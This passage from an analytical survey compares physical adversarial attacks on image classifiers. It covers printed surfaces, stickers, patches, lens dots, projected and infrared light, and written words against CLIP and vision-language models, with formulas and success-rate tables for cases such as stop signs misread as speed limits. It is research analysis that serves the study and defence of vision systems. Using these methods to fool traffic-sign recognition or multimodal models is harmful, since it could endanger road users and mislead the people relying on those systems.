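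Targets were easier to reach from logos than from real signs. Sitawarin and colleagues tried 20 random targets for each of seven logos and each of 22 pictures of real signs. On the computer, the attack produced the target in 85.7% of cases with logos and 54.3% with real signs. Under random changes of angle, brightness and size, the figures were 65.1% and 36.7%. The researchers also started with blank coloured discs, on which the attack could use any colours but only inside a given shape, such as a heart or a few words. The discs did worse than the logos, which the researchers attribute to the tighter restriction on where the pattern could go.

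A free choice of starting object also changes what "achievable" means. If the attacker can use any object in a collection *O*, a target needs to work for only one of them:

$$A_\tau(O)=\bigcup_{o\in O}A_\tau(o)$$

If *O* includes a blank board and the attacker can print anything on it, they can reach every sign on the list by printing that sign. The problem is difficult because people must see something harmless. With a free start, the result therefore depends on how closely the object can resemble the target before someone notices.

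Lenticular printing avoids even this restriction. It places two pictures under a sheet of narrow lenses, so a camera captures one picture while a driver at a different height sees the other. Sitawarin and colleagues made three such signs, one of which changed between "turn left" and "speed limit 60". In every test, the classifier correctly identified the sign visible from the camera's position. Any pair of signs should work with any classifier if the two viewing angles differ enough.

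For their road tests, Sitawarin and colleagues printed two altered signs of each kind and filmed them from an approaching car. Among the frames in which the system detected a sign, the classifier reported the target in 96.5% for the blank discs, 92.8% for the real signs and 52.5% for the logos. The logos had done best in simulation, and the researchers suggest they may have done worst on the road because their target class was more difficult. The real signs were speed limits with other speed limits as targets, which probably made the attack easier.

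These rates also reflect selection, since the researchers had picked signs that performed well in simulation. The effect is clearest on a second network that the attack hadn't used. The better of the two blank discs fooled it in 97.7% of frames, although the average disc succeeded only 6% of the time in simulation. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), Morgulis and colleagues later extended the method to speed-limit signs and tested full-size prints from a car.

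### Success by target class

None of these printed attacks has a reported success rate for each target class. Athalye and colleagues' 200 pairs would best show which targets fail on many objects, but the paper presents them only as a histogram. It is therefore unclear whether the poor results come from a few difficult targets, a few difficult objects or particular combinations of the two.

Results from digital attacks suggest that success can depend heavily on the target class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports success rates by target class for attacks on digitally edited pictures from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. Across five networks, attacks targeting "bicycle" succeeded 85 to 96% of the time, while those targeting "road" succeeded only 15 to 27% of the time. The paper's explanation is that classifiers recognise some classes by features such as colours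 or broad, smooth patterns, which are hard to imitate with adversarial changes. A printer can easily produce broad areas of colour, so a class like "road" might be easier to reach with a printed surface than with faint digital noise.

Rankings from digital tests don't always hold on paper. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 altered ballot marks to compare six attacks on four classifiers. On the computer, the most effective attacks capped either the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any one value. In print, the most effective capped either the Euclidean distance or the sum of all the changes, depending on the classifier. Ballot marks have only two classes, blank and filled, so any misclassification gives the attacker's target class, and the experiment can't show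 which targets are difficult to reach in print.

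## Stickers, patches and layers on the lens

A sticker usually changes much less of the picture than an all-over print, but it can go on an object that already exists, beside one, or on the camera. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, give a formula for patches that fits all three:

$$x'=(1-\mu)\,x+\mu\,p$$

Here *x* is a pixel's original colour and *p* is the sticker's colour at that point. The opacity *μ* runs from 0, where there is no sticker, to 1, where the sticker hides everything behind it.

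| Kind of sticker | Opacity *μ* | Where it appears in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the object | 1 inside the marks | On the object, turning and shrinking with it |
| Patch beside the object | 1 inside the patch | Anywhere in view, including the background |
| Dots on the lens | Well below 1, fading outwards | At the same place in every picture |

An opaque mark or patch can give a pixel any printable colour, while a dot on the lens can only tint the colour already there.

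### Marks on the object

Eykholt and colleagues confine their search to part of the object with a mask *M*, which is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ \lambda\,\|M\delta\|\;+\;N(\delta)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\ell\big(x_i+T_i(M\delta),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps the change small, and *N* penalises colours the printer can't make. The last term averages the targeted loss over photographs *xᵢ* of the object, where *Tᵢ* turns and resizes the sticker to match each one.

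The mask's position affected the attack's success, so the attack uses two searches. The first can change any part of the sign, but a penalty on the sum of all the changes concentrates them in a few places. The second uses a mask placed over those places.

| Classifier | Source and target | Change | Targeted success | Labels reported in the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA signs | Stop to speed limit 45 | Black and white blocks | 15 of 15 views | None |
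| LISA signs | Stop to speed limit 45 | Graffiti lettering | 10 of 15 | Stop 4, yield 1 |
| LISA signs | Right turn to stop | Printed sign, altered only over the arrow | 11 of 15 | Added lane 3, yield 1 |
| German signs | Stop to speed limit 80 | Black and white blocks | 12 of 15 | Stop 2, keep right 1 |
| Inception v3 | Microwave to phone | One sticker | 9 of 10 | Microwave 1 |
| Inception v3 | Coffee mug to cash machine | One sticker | 10 of 14 | Pitcher 4 |

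The graffiti and the mug's sticker missed for different reasons. In most of the graffiti's five misses, all from 10 feet away or closer, the attack was too weak to change the label from "stop". Eykholt and colleagues suspect that the lettering didn't fit the areas that matter most to the classifier. The mug's sticker missed only from two feet away or more, where "pitcher" sometimes scored higher than "cash machine".

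In frames sampled from a moving car, the blocks on the stop sign produced "speed limit 45" 84.8% of the time. The blocks on the sign for the German classifier caused it to misclassify the sign in 87.5% of frames.

In all these tests, Eykholt and colleagues cropped the pictures by hand to match the ones used in the search. When they cropped at random, keeping at least most of the sign, targeted success averaged 70% on the LISA classifier and 60% on the German one, while untargeted success was 90% and 100%. With a threshold of 80%, the two speed limits are achievable only with the careful cropping. A real car has to find and crop the sign itself, so the lower figures may be closer to what an attacker could expect.

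These experiments cover five target classes in all, with only one per object on any given classifier. Eykholt and colleagues don't explain how they chose the targets, so readers can infer little from the high success rates about the classes they left out.

### Patches that supply their own features

A patch can work without touching the object at all. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, look for the pattern *p* that does best on average over many pictures *x*, positions *l* and transformations *t*, such as rotation and scaling:

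$$\hat p=\underset{p}{\arg\max}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}}\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

*A* pastes the transformed patch into the picture. Expectation over transformation usually averages over views of one object, but this version also averages over unrelated scenes. The pattern therefore has to contain features that the network associates with the target, rather than depend on altering the features of a particular banana or mug.

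Brown and colleagues think adversarial patches work because ImageNet pictures often contain several things but have only one correct label. A network trained on them learns to classify an image by whatever stands out most, and a patch can stand out more than any real object.

A small patch can outweigh a larger object if it adds more to its class's logit per unit of area. Suppose, as a simplification, that each part of the picture adds to a class's logit in proportion to its area, and that the whole picture has an area of 1. A banana that fills 40% of the picture and adds 10 per unit of area raises the "banana" logit by 4. A photograph of a toaster that raises the "toaster" logit at the same rate would have to fill more than 40% of the picture to exceed that. A patch that adds 100 per unit of area to the "toaster" logit needs to fill only a little over 4%, so the banana can stay in full view.

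In this model, the source class matters only because the patch must overcome its logit's lead over the target's. The target class matters more, because the patch must raise its logit much more than that of any similar class. A patch meant to produce one breed of dog, for example, may raise another breed's logit nearly as much.

Brown and colleagues pasted patches of various sizes into random ImageNet pictures, 400 for each size. Larger patches succeeded more often, and the patches did far better than a picture of a real toaster. When they laid a printed patch on a table beside a banana, VGG-16's top class changed from "banana", with a score of 97%, to "toaster", with a score of 99%. The patch also had some effect on a phone app whose network they hadn't used, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

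They say that patches can make a classifier output any target class, but "toaster" is the only target they report.

### Ten targets and newer networks

Pintor and colleagues made patches for ten ImageNet classes: "soap dispenser", "cornet", "plate", "banana", "cup", "typewriter keyboard", "electric guitar", "hair spray", "sock" and "cellular phone". Each patch was 50 pixels square, about 5% of the picture. They optimised each patch on three networks together and pasted it into 5,000 pictures.

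| Network | Correct without patch | Correct with patch | Target reported | Target in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (used in the search) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-18 (used in the search) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 73.9% |
| AlexNet (used in the search) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 50.4% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 31.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
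| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% | 0.3–0.5% | 1.7–2.6% |

The networks in the last row were trained on attacked pictures for robustness. The patches still cut their accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points but almost never produced the target. On Inception v3 and GoogLeNet, the target ranked in the top five about three times as often as it came first, so the patches often raised its score but not enough to make it the highest.

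The published rates are averages over the ten targets, so they don't show which targets are easy to reach. The average was 61% on SqueezeNet, so at most seven of the ten patches can have reached 80% there. On Inception v3 it was 10.6%, so at most one can have. These limits apply only to these ten patches, and a patch optimised on Inception v3 itself or made for a particular object could do much better.

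The same patches have even less effect on some newer networks. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports success rates of 0.71% and 0.67% on the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, compared with 58% on SqueezeNet. These are probably targeted rates, since the SqueezeNet figure is close to the one Pintor and colleagues found. Adding noise to the pictures raised success to 5.70% on ViT-B/16 and 10.75% on Swin-Tiny, perhaps because noise weakens the object's own features more than the patch's.

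Transformers aren't immune to patches, however. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested untargeted patches made on convolutional networks and found that several transformers failed to recognise a person in 40% to over 99% of pictures. The two results suggest that a patch made on other networks can still hide an object from a transformer, but is much less likely to produce a chosen label.

Targeted success depends on how the patch is made as well as on its size. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) compares methods using patches 64 pixels square. Targeted success was 11% for one earlier white-box method, 78% for another, LaVAN, and 95% for G-Patch, a black-box method. The paper reports a targeted rate of 99.98% and an overall rate of 99.83% for its own method, but these can't both be right for the same set of pictures.

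The closest thing to a breakdown by target class comes from digital patterns that cover the whole image. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* tried five ImageNet targets, "hen", "Labrador retriever", "amphibious vehicle", "jeans" and "sombrero", and singles out the Labrador as hard to reach. The paper gives the same explanation as for "road", but competition from ImageNet's many other dog breeds may also be a cause, and would affect a patch too.

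### Dots on the lens

Li and colleagues print their dots on a transparent film and put it over the lens, so each dot is out of focus and becomes a blurred spot. In the formula at the start of this section, *p* is the dot's colour, and the opacity at pixel (*i*, *j*) is

$$\mu(i,j)=\mu_{\max}\,e^{-d^{\beta}},\qquad d=\frac{(i-i_c)^2+(j-j_c)^2}{r^2}$$

The spot's centre is at (*i_c*, *j_c*), *r* is its radius, and *β* sets how sharply the spot fades. In one of the paper's examples, *μ*_max is 0.3, *β* is 1 and *r* is 40 pixels, in a picture 224 pixels wide. That spot leaves 70% of the original colour at its centre and 89% at 40 pixels from the centre.

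Li and colleagues photographed 50 printed dots to find the radius, opacity and fading that a real dot produces, and then held those three values fixed. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot makes the spot fainter without shrinking it. The attacker can choose only the position of each dot and its colour, from a set of ten.

For each dot, the search tries every colour at every point of a 45 by 45 grid, which gives 20,250 options. It keeps the best option, moves on to the next dot, and repeats until nothing improves. It then adjusts the positions slightly. Because it changes one dot at a time, it can miss changes that help only when made together.

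An attack with the sticker is also harder than one with a mark on a single object, because the same dots have to work on every member of the source class. Li and colleagues optimised each pattern on about 1,000 ImageNet pictures of that class. They tested six-dot patterns on other ImageNet pictures in simulation, then filmed real objects through printed stickers, recording 1,000 frames for each pair of classes. The classifier was ResNet-50.

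| Source and target | Simulated, many pictures | Printed, one object |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard to mouse | 36% | 54.8% |
| Keyboard to space bar | – | 52.2% |
| Street sign to guitar pick | 34% | 60.5% |
| Street sign to envelope | – | 52.5% |
| Coffee mug to candle | – | 42.7% |
| Street sign to 50 random classes | 33% | – |
| 50 random classes to 50 others | 31% | – |

The five printed stickers produced the target class in just over 52% of frames on average. With these stickers, four of the targets are achievable at a threshold of 50% of frames, and none at 80%.

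The test with 50 random targets is more informative about the rest of the list. The average was 33%, so anywhere from none to 20 of the 50 targets could have reached 80%. This simulated figure probably understates what the dots can do to a single object, since it averages over many street signs. "Guitar pick" scored about the same as the average random target in simulation, yet its printed sticker worked in 60.5% of frames. Other random targets might also do better in print, but Li and colleagues didn't print them.

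Two of the five printed targets are obviously linked to the source class, since a space bar is part of a keyboard and a mouse often lies next to one. That may explain why a single dot was enough to make the classifier label 27.9% of the simulated keyboards as mice. Three dots raised this to 32.0%, seven to 38.2% and ten to 49.6%, with no sign of levelling off. Li and colleagues stopped at six dots on the printed stickers to keep them inconspicuous.

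They also tried dots of any colour, size and opacity, including ones that no printer could make. With these dots, the classifier labelled street signs as "projector" 83% of the time. The target class was different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the optics limit the attack more than the search does.

### A display in front of the camera

A printed film can't change once it is on the lens. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes EvilEye, which replaces the film with a transparent display that can show a different pattern for each object. The display adds light to the picture, whereas a printed dot also blocks some. Han and colleagues used 100 dots per pattern and trained a network on 10,000 examples to predict how the camera would record the patterns.

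The attack works well in bright light. Against a classifier for 17 LISA signs, it caused a wrong label in 88.7% of frames at 3,000 lux indoors. With a filter to darken the scene, it still worked more than 80% of the time in direct sunlight, at up to 60,000 lux. A separate pattern for each kind of sign worked much better than one pattern for all of them.

However, Han and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, and their search only pushed the classifier away from the true class. One of their diagrams shows a stop sign classified as a speed limit, but they report no targeted success rate. An attacker who can switch patterns can use a different target for each sign on a route. Switching doesn't add to the classes the attacker can reach on a single sign unless they also retune the pattern as conditions change. Without retuning, any gain would have to come from the larger number of dots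 and the brighter light, and nobody has measured that gain for named targets.

### Written words and CLIP

For some models, the sticker needs no optimised pattern, because the attacker can simply write the name of the target on it. CLIP turns a picture and each class name into embeddings and reports the name whose embedding is closest to the picture's:

$$\hat y=\underset{k}{\arg\max}\ \cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(x),\,E_{\text{text}}(\text{name}_k)\big)$$

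CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and their captions, and a caption often repeats words that are visible in the picture. A picture of the word "pizza" therefore gets an embedding near the one for the text "pizza", much as a picture of a pizza does. An attacker can raise a target class's score by showing CLIP the class's name, without access to the model and without searching for a pattern, as an ordinary classifier would require. In principle this works for any class with a name, including classes that the operator adds later.

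Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, first tested this by putting handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed the classification. To measure success, they then added text digitally in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

| Target class | Text added | Share of pixels changed | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
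| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best text Goh and colleagues found worked 97% of the time. They got these results with a classifier they trained on CLIP's image features, so writing can work even when the classifier doesn't compare the picture with class names. The text doesn't have to be the class name. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for units in the network that respond both to an object and to related words.

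They also searched the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked well, which is how they found "shark". All these rates are therefore for words chosen because they worked well, and a typical class name should do worse.

Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, tested the 579 ImageNet class names that consist of a single word. They added each one digitally to 30,940 pictures that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, had classified correctly. Targeted success varied widely from word to word. They sorted the words into three groups, with success below 5%, between 5% and 20%, and above 20%, and called the last group highly effective, though a word in that group can still fail on most pictures. An attacker can write any class name, but many names won't reliably make the classifier output that class.

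Attacks were also more successful when the model gave the correct class a lower score and when the picture's embedding was more similar to the word's. This similarity could help an attacker choose an affinity target for a given object without running any attacks. It measures what the model tends to confuse, and Wang and colleagues point out that it needn't match similarity in meaning.

In a fair number of cases, the model predicted a class that was neither the true one nor the written one. The word had moved the embedding, but a third class was closest. "Shark" may have had this problem in the earlier test, since ImageNet contains several kinds of shark and the word could refer to any of them.

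Goh and colleagues note that writing the target's name on an object works only against models whose units respond to both words and objects. Training a network on 17 kinds of traffic sign would not teach it to connect the word "phone" with a phone. Eykholt and colleagues put graffiti spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" on a stop sign, but it worked as a pattern of dark and light shapes.

Models that can read remain vulnerable to written words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of word stickers and household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM in which written words lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. In the same benchmark, digital text had much the same effect as handwriting, which makes the large digital tests more relevant to real stickers. The fall in accuracy includes all errors, though, not just those in which the model reported the written word.

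Defenders can reduce the effect of written text on a model's predictions. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced this effect in CLIP to a small set of components in the later half of the network, which pass information from the writing to the final embedding. Switching them off improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22.06%, and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary pictures from the same 100 ImageNet classes. Because the defence removes the connection between the writing and the label, it should make many written targets harder to reach.

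Tests with real stickers are still small. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which proposes another defence, uses two sets of pictures of everyday objects with words on sticky notes. One has 171 pictures in 19 categories and the other has 110. Both sets are too small to measure success separately for hundreds of target classes.

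## Does light reach fewer target classes than print and stickers?

Sayles and colleagues couldn't pick target classes at random for their flickering lamp, and they blame its narrow choice of changes compared with stickers and 3D-printed objects. It is tempting to say the same of every attack with light, by an argument with three premises:

1. Light allows fewer kinds of change to the image than print or stickers do.
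2. An attack with fewer kinds of change reaches fewer target classes.
3. The classes it loses are the ones furthest in meaning from the source class.

### Whether light allows fewer kinds of change

"Light" covers very different devices. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which proposes a defence, groups an infrared spot, a laser line, an artificial shadow and projected graffiti as "light patches". A shadow can only darken a sign and a laser line can only brighten it, while a projector can draw a whole picture. Guesmi and colleagues also sort attacks by their real-world form. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* gives stickers, patches and light separate star ratings, which implies that each medium has one typical strength.

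The number of values an attacker can set varies widely within each medium. A pattern for Huang and Ling's projector has 256 by 256 points with three colour values each, or 196,608 values. Shrestha and colleagues began with the same number for a printed decal, but once they required printable colours, coarse detail and a plausible design, the optimiser controlled only 378. The lens sticker of Li, Schmidt and Kolter has six dots, each with two coordinates and a colour, for a total of 18 values. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) uses ready-made stickers and varies only how the attacker pastes them on, so it allows little more freedom than a laser beam, which has five values.

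Zimmer and colleagues see light as less limited than adversarial patches. They say projectors give nearly pixel-precise control over the full range of colours, while patches have constrained degrees of freedom. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses a projector in place of paint to test camouflage designs for vehicles.

These counts overstate what a projector can do. Opaque ink replaces a surface's colour, whereas the effect of projected light depends on the colour already there and is weaker in daylight. The camouflage tests took place in near-darkness to get enough contrast. The premise that light reaches fewer target classes than print and stickers is therefore close to true outdoors by day, even for a projector. It is false for a pale object in a dim room, where a projector can change the object's appearance far more freely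 than a few stickers can.

### Whether fewer kinds of change reach fewer classes

This is certain only when one perturbation set contains the other. With the same object, classifier, conditions and required success rate,

$$P_1\subseteq P_2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_\tau(P_1)\subseteq A_\tau(P_2)$$

because any change in *P*₁ that produces a target is also available in *P*₂. Eykholt and colleagues' posters and stickers come close to this. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, a poster could carry changes anywhere on the sign and the stickers only on certain parts. Even then, all that follows is that the stickers reach no more classes than the poster. They might reach just as many.

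Light and opaque stickers don't nest, because light can cover the whole object but can't hide any of it. Suppose that the surroundings supply 1 unit of light, a lamp can add up to 1 more, and surfaces reflect between 5% (black ink) and 90% (white paper). The camera, if nothing saturates it, can then record these brightnesses:

| Point on the object | Unaltered | With the lamp | With an opaque sticker |
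|---|---|---|---|
| Black, where a sticker may go | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.90 |
| Grey, where a sticker may go | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.05 to 0.90 |
| White, where a sticker may go | 0.90 | 0.90 to 1.80 | 0.05 to 0.90 |
| Grey, where no sticker may go | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.40 only |

The sticker can turn black print white, which the lamp can't do. The lamp can brighten white paper and reach the parts that the sticker leaves bare. Because each can make changes that the other can't, counting the changes doesn't settle which one reaches more classes. If a hundred lamp settings all push a mug towards "perfume" and two stickers produce "candle" and "menu", the lamp reaches one class and the stickers reach two.

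This objection is harder to sustain for an all-over print, which covers the whole object. On a dark or grey object, such a print could reproduce nearly everything this lamp does to the surface. The lamp would keep an advantage only on white areas and in the background.

But a lamp has another advantage, even over a print that can copy all its patterns, because the attacker can retune it. Sayles and colleagues prepare separate signals for different exposures and levels of ambient light, and switch between them. (They had to, because the search for one signal that worked in widely varying light didn't converge.) A print has to use the same pattern *p* in all conditions *c*, so for a target *t*

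$$\max_{p\in P}\ \Pr_c\big[C(I(o,p,c))=t\big]\;\le\;\Pr_c\big[\text{some } p\in P \text{ gives } C(I(o,p,c))=t\big]$$

The left side is the highest success rate a fixed print can achieve, and the right side is the rate an attacker could achieve by retuning the light perfectly. If one pattern works only at dusk, another works only at noon, and half the photographs are taken at each time, a print succeeds on 50% of them and a retuned lamp on 100%. If reaching the target class requires 80% success, only the lamp reaches it. Retuning helps only with conditions the attacker can measure. A light meter measures the ambient light but not the angle of a passing camera.

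The premise holds up better as a rule of thumb. Shrestha and colleagues tested nested sets of constraints on their vehicle decals. With the same decal size and number of search steps, the attack's success rate fell from 4.2% with no constraints to 0.1% with all of them. The attack was untargeted, but having fewer options probably wouldn't make target classes easier to reach.

The search can still make a more constrained attack do better than a less constrained one. When Shrestha and colleagues stopped the search after 400 steps instead of 3,000, a middle level of constraint did best, although the unconstrained search could in principle have found the same designs. Zimmer and colleagues likewise found that a coarser grid of infrared squares did better than single pixels. Results also depend on which changes are available, as the decals with different ink colours showed.

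### Whether the lost classes are the distant ones

Light can reach some distant classes, such as "perfume" for the coffee mug under the flickering lamp. But we can't tell from the affinity targets of Sayles and colleagues whether near targets would have been easier, because the selection rule excluded near targets.

Light also fails on near targets. In *VIPA*, the projector did badly at getting a water jug classified as a coffeepot, a near target, as well as a teddy bear as sunscreen, a far one.

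The infrared results in bright light are a better test, since they show which targets go first as the attack weakens. At 5,000 lux, Zimmer and colleagues got these simulated results on German signs:

| Source and targets | Kind of pair | Success at 2,000 lux | Success at 5,000 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other speed limits to the lowest | Similar | 92.5% | 4.7% |
| Other speed limits to the highest | Similar | 99.6% | 10.4% |
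| Stop to a speed limit | Dissimilar | 69.2% | 1.3% |
| Yield to four other signs | Dissimilar | 81% | 12% |
| Priority road to four other signs | Dissimilar | 95% | 20% |

Distance does not seem to decide which targets disappear. If it did, the speed limits should have lasted longest, but two of the three dissimilar groups did better than both similar ones. The stop sign's result is consistent with an effect of distance, but that sign was already the hardest source at 2,000 lux.

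The projector experiment of Gnanasambandam and colleagues provides some evidence on the other side. Two of their objects were soft (a cardigan and a teddy bear) and two were hard (a basketball and a mug). The targets also included two soft classes, "poncho" and "wool", and two hard ones, "buckler" and "whiskey jug". Attacks within a group succeeded in 20 of 32 cases, and attacks across groups in 11 of 32. The classifier's average confidence follows the same pattern for every object. For the cardigan, it was 0.85 for "poncho" and 0.74 for "wool", against 0.65 for "whiskey jug" and 0.48 for "buckler". This grouping is post hoc and reflects appearance at least as much as meaning, but it suggests that similar targets are easier to reach with a projector.

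Even a strong version of that finding wouldn't establish the premise that print reaches classes that light does not. Distant targets are also harder for other attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues photographed adversarial images printed on an office printer, the attack aimed at the least likely class lost the most effectiveness. If distance makes a target harder to reach with both light and print, it doesn't explain a difference between them.

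### The experiments side by side

| Perturbation and study | What the attacker controls | Opaque? | How targets were chosen | Number tried | Setting | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker, Sayles and colleagues | Colour of each row | No | By affinity | 35 pairs listed | Simulated | 64% on average |
| Flicker, Sayles and colleagues | Colour of each row | No | By affinity | 2 reported | Physical | 84% and 79% |
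| Flicker, Guo and colleagues | Colour of each row, with known frame timing | No | Conflicting signs that passed 60% | 31 pairs listed | Physical | About 90% on average |
| Projector, Gnanasambandam and colleagues | Colour of each point | No | Random | 15 on one book | Physical | 10 of 15 |
| Projector, Huang and Ling | Colour of each point | No | Ten per scene, no rule given | 130 pairs | Physical | 61–90%, by visibility |
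| Projector, *VIPA* | Colour of each point | No | No rule given | 5 pairs | Physical, many views | 32% |
| Infrared, Zimmer and colleagues | Which small squares stay unlit | No | Dangerous mistakes | 8 speed limits | Simulated, 10 lux | 76–99.9% |
| Infrared, Zimmer and colleagues | Which small squares stay unlit | No | Dangerous mistakes | 3 pairs | Physical, outdoors | 80–100% of patterns |
| Laser beam, Duan and colleagues | Five numbers | No | No targets | 0 | Both | Untargeted only |
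| Printed surface, Athalye and colleagues | Colour of each point | Yes | Random | 200 pairs | Simulated | 83% on average |
| Printed surface, Athalye and colleagues | Colour of each point | Yes | Random | 2 pairs | Physical | 82% and 59% |
| Printed surface, Huang and colleagues | Colour of each point and slight changes of shape | Yes | Random, but choice of objects unexplained | 20 objects | Physical | 76–92% |
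| Stickers on the object, Eykholt and colleagues | Colour and place of a few marks | Yes | No rule given | 4 targets | Physical | 67–100% |
| Patch, Pintor and colleagues | Each point in 5% of the picture | Yes | Fixed list | 10 targets | Simulated | 0.3–61%, by network |
| Lens dots, Li, Schmidt and Kolter | Position and colour of six dots | No | Random | 50 targets | Simulated | 33% on average |
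| Lens dots, Li, Schmidt and Kolter | Position and colour of six dots | No | No rule given | 5 pairs | Physical | 43–61% |
| Written word, Wang, Zhao and Larson | The word | Yes | Every one-word class name | 579 targets | Simulated | Under 5% to over 20%, by word |

The last column's figures for the simulated flickering lamp (64%) and the printed baseball (59%) are hard to compare, because the lamp's targets were picked for looking easy and the baseball's was random. The class lists and classifiers also differ, and Pintor and colleagues' patches show how much the classifier matters. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), one projector attack succeeded 100% of the time against a sign classifier but 77% against object detectors.

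The rates also depend on how visible the attack is allowed to be, as the range for Huang and Ling's projector shows. Some samples are also very small, such as the 15 random targets for the book.

The attacks also differ in how many photographs one pattern has to work on. The simulated infrared attack fits a new pattern to each photograph, while the lens dots have to work on a whole class of objects. Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on 24 aerial pictures. A single printable decal made for all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the pictures, while a separate printable decal for each picture succeeded on every one. The separate decals also had an easier task because the simulated printing errors were left out. In this test, the number of pictures mattered more than the printing constraints, since removing those constraints from the shared decal raised its success only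 to 58%.

Physical tests also differ in their scenes. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that a fixed patch's effect depends on the camera's path, its distance and the visual context. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that success rates over video frames therefore don't allow a fair comparison of patches.

The rows with random ImageNet targets are the most comparable. All-over print did best in them, followed by the projector and then the lens dots. Flicker failed on random targets, although Sayles and colleagues give no rate. These studies used four different networks, so the order is only suggestive. But it matches how much freedom the attacker had better than it matches the medium, since the lens sticker did worse than the projector and apparently better than flicker, and both of those use light.

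The print rows are also based on few physical targets, partly because each target requires a new object. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) states that printed attacks usually need extensive calibration before manufacture. Huang and Ling needed less than a minute per scene to compute, project and photograph their light patterns for ten targets on three networks. Researchers can test light on many targets quickly, so its failures are more likely to appear in the literature.

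### Comparisons on the same object

Several studies test two kinds of change under matching conditions, but those below each use only one medium. Huang and Ling come closest to a full test. They tried both a full projected pattern and a single coloured square on the same 13 scenes and three networks, with the same ten target classes. A full pattern can include any such square, so the single squares are a subset of the full patterns.

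| Network | Targeted, square | Targeted, full pattern | Untargeted, square | Untargeted, full pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0% | 68% | 15% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 0% | 92% | 8% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 83% | 23% | 100% |

The full patterns in this table are the ones with a visibility threshold of 7. They changed the picture about as much as the square did (7.6 to 8.1 in Euclidean distance, against 8.0 to 8.4 for the square), so the square didn't fail for lack of strength. It got the target into the network's top five classes in only four of 390 targeted attempts. Some of the gap may come from the search method, since the square's search had to photograph every candidate, while the full pattern's search used gradients from a simulation. The comparison is still good evidence that freedom in designing the pattern matters within one medium, because both attacks used the same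 projector.

Zimmer and colleagues compared three untargeted attacks that shape an infrared pattern on German signs, using the same colour model for all three but each attack's own search. Their scattered squares caused a wrong label 95.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for an earlier method called HotNCold and 74.6% for one that searches over the shape and location of patches. The last method did worst even though it could use the network's gradients, so that access didn't make up for its narrower choice of shapes. Zimmer and colleagues also attacked 100 stop signs at 120 lux and got a wrong label every time, which they call on par with published results for a visible-light projector. Both attacks succeed close to 100% of the time, so we can't tell from this comparison which is stronger.

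Eykholt and colleagues put two sticker designs on the same stop sign, with the same target class and classifier. The black and white blocks worked more often than the graffiti lettering, so even two sticker attacks can differ noticeably. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) tests sign classifiers against a universal patch, a square placed where it does the most harm, and black and white stickers. It also tests stickers of any colour, which gives another nested pair. Its attacks are all opaque and digital, so a direct comparison of the media would require adding a projector or lamp to the same test.
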